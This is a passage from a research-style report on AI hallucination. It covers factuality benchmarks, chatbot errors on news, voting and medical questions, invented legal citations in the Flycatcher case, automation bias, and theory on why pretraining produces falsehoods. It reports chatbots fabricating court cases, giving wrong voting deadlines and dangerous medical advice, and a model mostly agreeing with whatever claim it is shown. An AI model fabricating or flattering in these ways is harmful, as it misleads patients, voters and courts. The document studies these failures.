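OpenAI has measured how often its models state falsehoods in everyday use, based on real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing switched on. Its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 4.5% of claims by GPT-5's reasoning version were incorrect, and that 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the older o3 model, the figures were 12.7% and 22%. The chart labels these figures as hallucination rates, but they are shares of all claims and all responses, so they are not comparable with the rates on AA-Omniscience.

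GPT-5 dates from 2025, and its successors probably do better. A typical GPT-5 response contained about 7.5 claims. If each claim had an independent 4.5% chance of being false, about 29% of responses would contain an error. Only 4.8% contained a major error, so either most of the errors were minor or they were concentrated in a few responses. These figures don't show which, and the difference would matter to a hospital.

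News is another ordinary subject, and in some ways a harder one, because the answer may be only hours old. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a two-week test in February 2026, in which researchers asked six commercial chatbots 150 multiple-choice questions a day, drawn from that day's reporting by six regional BBC services. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% correct, and Grok 4 got 95.0%. The chatbots were less accurate in Hindi.

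Accuracy also fell sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. Decision-makers often ask such questions. The pharmacist might ask which dose of the antibiotic is safe "now that the patient has stopped the blood thinner", when the patient is still taking it. Multiple-choice questions also rule out fabrications, such as an invented clinical trial, because the model can only pick from a list.

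### Memory, search, documents and images

A model can go wrong in recalling a fact, in finding it or in reading it. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) tests these separately, in four parts:

- *Parametric* has 2,104 trivia questions that the model must answer from memory, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*.
- *Search* has 1,884 questions that the model answers with a web search tool, the same one for every model. Many require several facts in sequence. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, whom the model must first identify.
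- *Multimodal* has 1,522 questions about images, such as the genus of an animal in a photograph. An answer must be complete as well as correct.
- *Grounding* tests faithfulness to a document in the prompt.

The overall score is the average accuracy across the four parts. When Google DeepMind launched the suite in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the 15 models listed, at 68.8%. Those models are now old, so the scores don't show how current models perform.

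The scores also don't measure how often models state falsehoods, because a model loses marks in the image part for leaving something out, and the average mixes truthfulness with faithfulness. The scores for the separate parts are more useful. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, errors fell by 55% on the search questions and by 35% on the memory questions, so a buyer looking only at memory tests would have missed the larger improvement. The Grounding score is more relevant when choosing a model to summarise medical records, and the Search score when choosing one to find new drug warnings.

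### Answers that change from day to day

All of these tests report averages, but someone who asks a question once gets a single answer. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a study by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examines how much that answer depends on the day. Fact checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Human reviewers assessed the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

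TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the chatbots tested as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and dates the start of the test to mid-July 2026. The chatbots were reliable on many questions, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive ones. But some answers changed when the facts had not. For example, when asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship.

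Other errors came from old information. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave an outdated weekly asylum support rate of £8.86, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. An adviser who relied on that answer would tell an asylum seeker to expect too little money. Full Fact also found that several chatbots gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

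On 4 August Gemini wrongly said that 12,210 people had arrived in small boats in the first half of the year. It had taken the total up to and including 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals on 1 August. A reader who checked both source figures and the arithmetic could easily have missed this.

Full Fact's design is useful for revealing inconsistency but gives a poor estimate of the overall error rate. Five chatbots answering 22 questions a day for 70 days would produce about 7,700 answers, but those answers cover only 22 questions, most about Britain. Repeating questions adds much less evidence than asking new ones would, as with the 3,000 questions about the same thirty drugs.

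When Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models, the net scores barely changed. The models' individual answers may still have differed between runs, because an answer that changes from right to wrong can cancel out another that changes from wrong to right.

The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* reports an experiment that measured how often ChatGPT changes its answer to the same question. Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and colleagues took 719 hypotheses from business research papers and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether the research supported each one. In 2025, GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time, but it was right all ten times on only 72.9% of the hypotheses. It also recognised only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses, so it mostly agreed with whatever statement it was given. GPT-5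 mini is a small, outdated model, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current models. A hospital could still use the method by asking each test question ten times and counting it as passed only if every answer is right.

### From short answers to long reports

Most of these tests score short answers, but lawyers and doctors often want long documents, which have more chances to include an error. At GPT-5's rate of 4.5%, about 90% of the fifty-claim medication reviews imagined earlier would contain at least one false claim if errors were independent. The real figure could be higher or lower, because ChatGPT's users mostly don't ask for medication reviews.

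Long documents are also harder to grade because a grader has to split the text into atomic claims, decide which ones matter and find evidence for each.

Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal test from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The test has 120 private tasks across 24 areas of legal practice. Three judges grade each piece of work against a list of criteria, and the work is also compared with the task's source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. A court would treat a brief with one invented case similarly. But the comparison tests whether the work is faithful to the source documents, not whether it is true.

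## What has happened when courts, patients and voters relied on model answers?

Courts have received briefs that cite cases that language models invented, and judges have punished some of the people who filed them. In medicine and elections, the best evidence comes from experiments and tests, which measure answers and choices but not what happened to people afterwards.

### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

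In December 2024 two companies named Flycatcher, one of them a toy company, sued many businesses in New York for trademark infringement. In June 2025 Steven Feldman, a lawyer for Affable Avenue, one of the defendants, asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Katherine Polk Failla recounts what followed in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*.

Two days after the filing, Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed Feldman a list of bad citations. At least thirteen of the cases didn't exist, and eight real ones didn't contain the words Feldman had quoted from them. Feldman asked MacMull to check a new draft and falsely claimed that he had already told the court about the problem. MacMull then told the court himself.

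Failla ordered Feldman to explain. His response discussed the scribes of ancient Ashurbanipal at length and quoted *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that first made invented citations notorious. The quoted words came from an article on a law firm's website and do not appear in *Mata*. In July Failla warned him that using new technology did not excuse him from checking his cases. In August he submitted another brief, which cited a decision called *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. The volume and page he gave were those of an appeal in an unrelated criminal case. He had cited the correct *Himmelstein* case in an earlier letter.

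At a hearing that month, Failla put Feldman under oath and asked why a quarter of the cases in his first brief were hallucinations. He corrected the figure to 14 out of 60. He could have checked the cases at a law library with free access to the main legal databases, but said he "didn't have the time". He said he had found cases through Google and an AI-assisted search tool and put the brief through three rounds of review by AI programs, but had never checked the citations himself.

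Failla did not believe much of this account. If it is true, the three reviews were of little use. For 14 fakes to remain after three independent checks that each caught half, the draft would have had to contain 112, but the brief cited only 60 cases. Either the programs tended to miss the same errors or, as Feldman suggested, they introduced new ones.

On 5 February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its arguments. According to National Law Review (2026), she did so because Feldman, Affable's lawyer, kept filing fake citations after repeated warnings. She did not object to the use of AI for legal research. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remaining remedy is presumably to sue Feldman.

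On 9 October Failla also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had exposed the citations. Failla had cut the lawyer's fees by 10% from $42,090, mainly because Feldman had limited means. The original amount covered about 73 hours at the approved rate of $575 an hour, including time spent preparing the fee claim, and checking the citations before filing would have taken far less time.

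### Counting the court decisions

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions like Failla's. Charlotin, a French lawyer, includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on material hallucinated by AI, and some in which AI use was only alleged. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026. Of the 1,492 from the United States, it attributed 885 to people without a lawyer and 587 to lawyers.

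Most of the errors are inventions. Legal Reader (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors and found that 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. Misrepresentations are probably undercounted, because someone has to read the real case to catch one, while a simple search exposes an invented case.

The number of decisions grew quickly in 2025. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put the worldwide total at 712, about 90% of them written that year. The pace seems to have levelled off in 2026. Charlotin listed 1,455 cases on 17 May, and *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives 1,545 on 4 June. The count rose by about five a day between the October total and 17 May, and by about the same rate from then to 4 June.

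The number of American cases grew at a roughly steady rate in 2026. Legal Reader reports 574 in the first half of the year, or about 3.2 a day, and the total kept growing at about 3.3 a day from June to October. Legal Reader's figure for all of 2025 is lower, at 526, which is consistent with a steady rate in 2026 if most of the increase took place during 2025. The steady rate could mean that models invent cases less often while more people use them, or that judges no longer write about every fake.

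Charlotin's database can't show how often models invent cases, because it records only some of the errors and nobody knows even roughly how many court filings people have prepared with AI. If people in the United States had used AI to prepare 100,000 filings, the 1,492 decisions would equal about 1.5% of them. If they had used it for ten million, the figure would be about 0.015%.

Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) notes that the count, then 719, was tiny beside all the litigation in American courts. Most of those cases may have involved no AI, so the comparison doesn't show how often court filings prepared with AI cite invented cases.

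The count of cases with errors is incomplete too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that the public sees only the cases in which somebody caught the error and a court reported it. Even those are hard to count. In early June, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw had put warnings on 889 and 797, respectively.

For the same reason, the database can't show which model is safest for legal work. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers name a tool. Of those, about 57 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model and 14 mention Claude, but ChatGPT may appear more often because it has more users.

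Few of these cases ended as badly as *Flycatcher*. Vaquill counted 116 professional sanctions among the 587 entries and found a median amount of $3,000 among those with a recorded penalty or fee award. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

An invented case can also get into the databases that people use to check citations. When the judge in *Mata* attached one of the fake decisions to the ruling, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the fake decision's full text, with links to other fake cases. UNC Law Library reports that the companies removed the text within days.

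### Diagnosing simulated patients

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its AI system diagnosed difficult cases far more accurately than doctors did. The system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that ask questions, order tests and discuss possible diagnoses. It starts with only the patient's initial complaint and has to decide what to find out next. The doctors were generalists who worked alone but could consult reference materials. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the results:

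| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

Most of the advantage came from the underlying language model. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, diagnosed 78.9% of the complex cases correctly. MAI-DxO added about four percentage points and lowered the estimated cost of testing by about $3,000 per case. It did not significantly improve accuracy or cost on the emergency cases.

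These results would easily meet a standard of doing no worse than the doctors in the study. MAI-DxO made about a quarter as many errors as the doctors on the complex cases and a little over a third as many on the emergency cases. It was still wrong in one of every five or six cases, which is too often to start a dangerous treatment based on its diagnosis alone.

No real patient took part. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier version of the test, in which a language model called the Gatekeeper held the case file and released information on request. The newer study also used an AI agent to retrieve details from existing records. A real patient, unlike these systems, may forget when the pain started or leave out an embarrassing symptom. Earlier doctors had also done some of the work of finding the relevant facts when they chose what to record in the case file.

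Today Headline's *Microsoft AI diagnoses complex medical cases with 85% accuracy, study finds* reports that the earlier test included no healthy people and nobody with a mild illness, so it couldn't show how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there. The emergency cases only partly fix this, because they came from patients whom a hospital later admitted. The comparison also left out the specialists and medical teams who would normally handle the hardest cases. Microsoft plans a hospital study in which consenting patients will use the system alongside their usual care.

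Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes another system, besides MAI-DxO, that has beaten doctors. In a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, also in *Science*, an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors in tests that included real emergency department cases. In one case it found a history of lupus in the records and correctly suggested that this might explain the patient's condition.

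### Members of the public with a chatbot

A patient at home has to describe symptoms without knowing which ones matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom.

Each participant read one or two of ten invented scenarios, whose causes ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They had to choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group, the control group, used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed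 the relevant conditions.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

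In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out important details. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Participants then failed to pass on about half of the correct suggestions they received, partly because someone without medical training had little basis for choosing between the suggestions. A typical conversation offered about two possible conditions, and only 34% of all those suggested were correct.

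Some failures were clearly the models' own. Two participants sent very similar messages describing symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room, advice that could have been fatal if followed in a real emergency.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their results in each scenario barely predicted people's results. MAI-DxO's results should be treated with caution for the same reason, since they also depend on a simulated exchange of information, although its "patient" had a different job.

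The study took place in 2024 and the three models it tested are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. Better models will probably know more medicine, but a lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem in this study. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three newer models answered many patient questions about breathing problems safely, and GPT-5.5 did best. All three still made major safety errors, particularly in urgent and high-risk situations, and sometimes treated a case as less urgent than it was.

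### Questions about how to vote

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports a test of seven chatbots before the American midterm elections in November. The consulting firm Dewey Square Group ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using real questions from voters about candidates, policies and voting rules.

In October, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were inaccurate or out of date. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The second figure matters more to voters because a missed registration deadline can't be undone before the election.

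Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting rules, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of these questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. When asked how to vote in one Michigan district, Claude gave online and mail registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

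Microsoft replied that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections and was still testing them. Anthropic objected that the researchers had reached Claude partly through an application programming interface, a connection meant for software, so some safeguards may not have been active. Innovating for the Public Good answered that it had compared this method with Claude's ordinary website and found similar results, which would mean that ordinary users met roughly the same errors. NPR describes the comparison as internal, so outsiders can't easily judge it.

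In an earlier test, described in AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections threaten to keep voters from* (2024), election officials and AI researchers rated more than half of the answers from five models as inaccurate. The two tests used different questions and grading methods, so the drop to 13.9% doesn't measure how much chatbots have improved. Neither test followed actual voters, and it is not known how many people missed a deadline because of a chatbot.

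### Why people miss false statements

A false answer often looks exactly like a true one. Legal citations always have the same format, Charlotin told AFP, so a model can easily produce a fake by following the pattern. No lawyer knows every past case, so experience is little help in spotting a fake, and the only way to find out whether a citation is real is to look it up.

People also trust a model that sounds sure of itself. One participant in Bean and colleagues' study explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". AFP describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft that Claude had written for a lawyer. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, believing it was now accurate. The judge found seven fabricated or misrepresented quotations in the filing.

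Checking takes time, and most checks find nothing. If verifying a citation takes five minutes and 1% of a model's citations are false, a lawyer would need more than eight hours, on average, to find each fake. As models improve, errors become rarer and checking feels more pointless, even though the next fake could be as harmful as the last. Studies reviewed in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* suggest that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. They also suggest that explanations don't reliably help, and can occasionally make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

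Accepting a machine's advice without enough scrutiny is called automation bias, and researchers have measured it by deliberately giving doctors bad advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, respectively. The product was not a language model, and real systems may be wrong less often than this one. Fluent prose could plausibly make automation bias worse, but according to the review, the studies it found did not test this directly.

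Training doesn't remove the bias either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which NEJM Clinician summarises, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. Doctors randomly assigned to receive advice with serious errors inserted scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free advice.

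These experiments measure the damage done by bad advice, but a hospital also needs to know how that compares with the benefit of good advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) looked at both in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant's suggestions and the rest without any outside help. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it.

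The researchers also ran the assistant out of sight during the unassisted consultations, to measure how often doctors would make the same mistake anyway. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Doctors and the model can evidently make the same mistake independently on a hard case. Automation bias may account for the 17-point difference, but the difference was not statistically significant in a study this small. The assistant's benefit may also be smaller in practice, since doctors can normally look things up. The authors' listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

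A model can help a great deal when its answers are good. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with access to a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without it. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with the model got the diagnosis right, and none of the others did.

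### Whose errors did the harm?

A truthful model would have prevented the voting errors. Someone who asks a model for a registration deadline is not foolish to believe the date it gives, though an official website would have been safer. The model also erred when it advised a person with a possible brain bleed to lie down, since the person had described the symptoms well enough for another user to get the right answer.

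In *Flycatcher*, either a truthful model or a careful lawyer would have kept the fake cases out of the filings. The model produced them, but Feldman had a professional duty to read what he cited, and he kept filing fakes after a colleague and a judge had told him about them. By then he bore most of the blame, although his client suffered the worst consequences.

Many of the failures in Bean and colleagues' study would have happened even with a truthful model. A model can give only true answers about the symptoms a patient reports and still miss one the patient left out. Asking better questions, as a doctor does, could reduce this problem, but that is a different skill from avoiding false statements.

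Models clearly did better than people at diagnosing from a well-prepared record. In Bean and colleagues' study, models alone also did better than people using them, so adding a person doesn't automatically make the process safer. Suppose a model gives a wrong diagnosis in 1% of cases and a doctor reviews every one. If the doctor caught 99% of the errors, 0.01% of cases would go wrong. If doctors accepted wrong suggestions as often as the doctors in the consultation experiment did, the figure would be about 0.56%. That experiment used unusually hard cases, and a hospital's own doctors might catch far more errors, but the hospital would have to test them with known errors to find out.

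## Why does learning to predict text not teach a model what is true?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting true and false text alike, but it still teaches the model many facts, because the most common way to finish a sentence is often the true one. To predict the word after "The capital of France is", a model has to learn that the capital is Paris. Pretraining fails to teach a fact when people often write something false instead, or when the fact appears too rarely for the model to learn it.

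If someone marked every sentence in the training text as true or false, developers could remove popular falsehoods, but rare facts would still be missing. A model trained only on true text can therefore still state falsehoods, and under some assumptions it inevitably will.

### Popular falsehoods

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) report that GPT-3 answered 14,812 when asked to multiply 1,241 by 123. The right answer is 152,643, and a model that had learned more from its training text would be more likely to give it. But learning the text better doesn't correct what they call *imitative falsehoods*, which are false answers that are probable given the training text. For example, if nine documents in ten repeat the old leaflet's claim that the pharmacist's antibiotic is safe and one gives the correction, a model that predicts those documents perfectly will answer "safe" nine times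 out of ten.

To measure the problem, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They tested about half the questions on GPT-3 while writing them, and dropped any that it consistently got right. An answer passed if it asserted nothing false, so "I don't know" passed.

The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 gave a true but unhelpful answer about glass, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

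The researchers had kept questions that GPT-3 got wrong, so the wording of those questions might have confused the models for reasons unrelated to misconceptions. To check, they tested the models on ordinary trivia questions with the same sentence structure, and the larger models did better than the smaller ones. This suggests that the larger models had learned the misconceptions as well as the facts.

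These results are now out of date. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that the highest-scoring models are now often the most capable ones. Post-training probably explains much of the change, since OpenAI notes that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

The test has also turned out to be flawed. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without using the questions. Evans and colleagues then released a version with two options per question, but *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that superficial features of the answers still revealed which one was true. Its project page offers a cleaned set that keeps only 476 of 790 questions, although the ranking of 14 models stayed largely the same.

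*HalluLens* (2025) reports that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or outdated, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that the benchmark's questions have leaked into training data. A high TruthfulQA score is therefore weak evidence that a current model is truthful.

### Missing facts

Removing every falsehood from the training text would not stop a model from making false statements. OpenAI reports that it asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the researcher Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A model can make this mistake even if nobody has ever published a wrong date, because it has learned what birthdays look like and can produce a plausible one for anybody.

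Kalai and colleagues explain such errors by comparing two tasks, writing a valid text and recognising one. They prove that a pretrained model which is bad at recognising valid texts must also write invalid ones. The argument has three steps:

1. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each. The training text comes from a source, *p*, that produces only valid texts. The model gives every text a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in E.
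2. Set up a classification task called *is-it-valid*. Half of the examples are valid texts from the source, and the other half are errors picked at random from E.
3. Use the language model as the classifier. If it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, label the text valid, and otherwise label it an error. The share of examples that this rule gets wrong is err_iiv.

The theorem is then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

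The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a person's birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model departs from its source. It is the difference between how often the model produces a text from a certain set and how often the source does, where the set contains every text that the model gives a probability above 1/|E|.

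The proof covers both kinds of mistake the classifier can make. One is labeling an error as valid. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the classification task, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds more than twice as much to the model's error rate, err, as to the classifier's, err_iiv.

Now suppose the classifier labels some valid texts as errors because the model gives each of them a low probability. If these texts make up 20% of what the source produces, low-probability texts must also make up 20% of the model's output, give or take δ. Very little of that low-probability output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and each gets a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

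### An example with 1,000 birthdays

Suppose a source produces sentences that each give one person's birthday. It covers 1,000 people equally often and is always right, so 1,000 of the possible sentences are valid and the other 364,000 are errors. The training text is a sample that happens to leave out 200 of these people. The table compares three imaginary models.

| | Knows 800 birthdays, guesses the rest | Knows 800 birthdays, never mentions the rest | Knows nothing, guesses all |
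|---|---|---|---|
| err_iiv | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| \|V\|/\|E\| | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| δ | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Lowest error rate the theorem allows | 19.7% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Actual error rate | 19.9% | 0% | 99.7% |

The model that never mentions the other 200 people makes no errors, but it predicts its source poorly because the source mentions them 20% of the time. The pretraining penalty, −log p, grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a model that gives zero probability to a fifth of what the source produces gets the worst possible score on new text from that source.

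More generally, Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model produced its high-probability texts too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions. Once training reaches the best factor, δ is zero. A model can have a small δ without having learned much, like the one that guesses every birthday.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem either. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for models that respond to questions, in which "I don't know" counts as a valid answer. Authors write "I don't know" when they lack a fact themselves, so a model that imitates their text learns how often they write it rather than learning to write it when the model lacks the fact.

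### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can list all the facts that a training text leaves out, but we can estimate how common they are using an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If we remove one example from the text and the fact in it appears nowhere else, that fact would be new to a model trained on the rest. The share of examples whose fact appears exactly once, called the *singleton rate*, therefore estimates the chance that the next example from the same source will contain a fact that wasn't in the training text.

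Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, meaning facts with no pattern that would let a model work out one from another. With N training examples and a singleton rate of sr, they prove that, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The proof in Kalai and colleagues' supplement relies on the answers being random. Because the training text contains no information about an unseen birthday, the result would be the same if someone picked the date after training had finished. On average, the classifier can then do no better than a coin flip on unseen facts. Its error rate is at least half the share of unseen facts, and the factor of 2 in the main theorem turns that half back into the whole share.

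Suppose 20% of the training examples contain a birthday that appears only once. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so 2/|E| is about 0.5%. The remaining term accounts for random variation in the sample and depends heavily on N.

| Training examples (N) | Allowance for luck | Lowest possible error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | no limit |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |

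With 100 million examples, a pretrained model must get at least 18% minus δ of birthdays wrong. With 10,000 examples, the formula gives a negative number, so it doesn't guarantee any errors.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a method that comes close to this limit. It memorises every fact in the training text and guesses at random about the rest, while saying "I don't know" as often as the source does. In this example its δ is zero and its error rate is at most about 20.1%, so the true limit can't be much higher than 18%.

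A model can get every fact that appears only once in its training data right, as the method just described does. That method's errors all concern facts that never appeared, and the singleton rate matters because it indicates how many such facts there are.

### What the theorems leave out

The theorems assume that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, and models copy some of them, so real error rates may be higher. The singleton theorem also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, and that people ask questions in the same proportions as those questions appear in the training text.

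The singleton theorem's requirement that facts have no pattern matters most for the hospital. A patient's current dose is close to an arbitrary fact, because a model can't learn it from medical texts. But the interaction between the antibiotic and the blood thinner follows from how the body breaks down the two drugs, and many documents describe it, so the theorem gives little reason to expect an error about it.

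A model can still make errors when few of the facts in its training data appear only once (a low singleton rate). Authors and libraries mention most publications several times, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest this may be because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Invented court cases may have a similar cause, since judges and lawyers cite leading decisions repeatedly.

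Errors caused by a poor model can disappear when the model improves. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered "2" or "3" when OpenAI's researchers asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Counting letters is hard for models because they process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason before answering, spelled the word out and correctly found one D.

Post-training is the biggest gap between the theorems and a working chatbot. Both limits subtract δ, which post-training can make large by rewarding something other than accurate text prediction. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after reinforcement learning. In the birthday example, a model that answers "I don't know" about the 200 missing people has a large δ but makes no errors. Its *stated* confidence can still be perfectly calibrated, because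 δ only measures how well the model imitates its source.

A model with a large δ can be truthful but isn't necessarily, since a model that always gives the same wrong birthday also has a large δ. The theorems therefore explain why falsehoods appear in pretraining, but not why they survive later training. Kalai and colleagues argue that they survive because most tests reward guessing.

### Testing the singleton rate

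Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They started with *bigram* models, which predict each item from only the item before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 new records. A generated record counted as a hallucination if it was false, such as one that paired a real film with the wrong director.

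As the share of facts that appeared once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from 0% to about 50%. The theory allows a slope of about one half because its limit subtracts miscalibration, which also increased with the singleton rate. But this slope means that the singleton rate alone is a poor estimate of the error rate. Miao and Kearns draw only qualitative conclusions because the exact relationship varied a lot between models.

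They then trained four small language models on invented biographies. Training text with fewer singletons again led to fewer false statements. The researchers also made calibration worse on purpose, by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. In T5-Small, one of the four models, this cut the share of generated statements that were false by about 40%. This fits the theorem, under which a less well calibrated model can make fewer errors.

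Repeating training examples is of limited use in reducing hallucination. In the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, it reduced hallucination by only 8–10% when done early in training and increased it when done late.

The 40% reduction also applies to biographies that the model wrote without being asked a question. A model can do better on that measure by writing more often about people whose facts it has learned. When the researchers asked T5-Small for specific facts, its accuracy stayed about the same after the repetition, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it. The pharmacist chooses the question, so a model that only writes more often about familiar subjects doesn't help.

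All four models are small and old, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a current model. Two of the theory's authors, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, reviewed the paper for the journal that published it.

### Must every model hallucinate?

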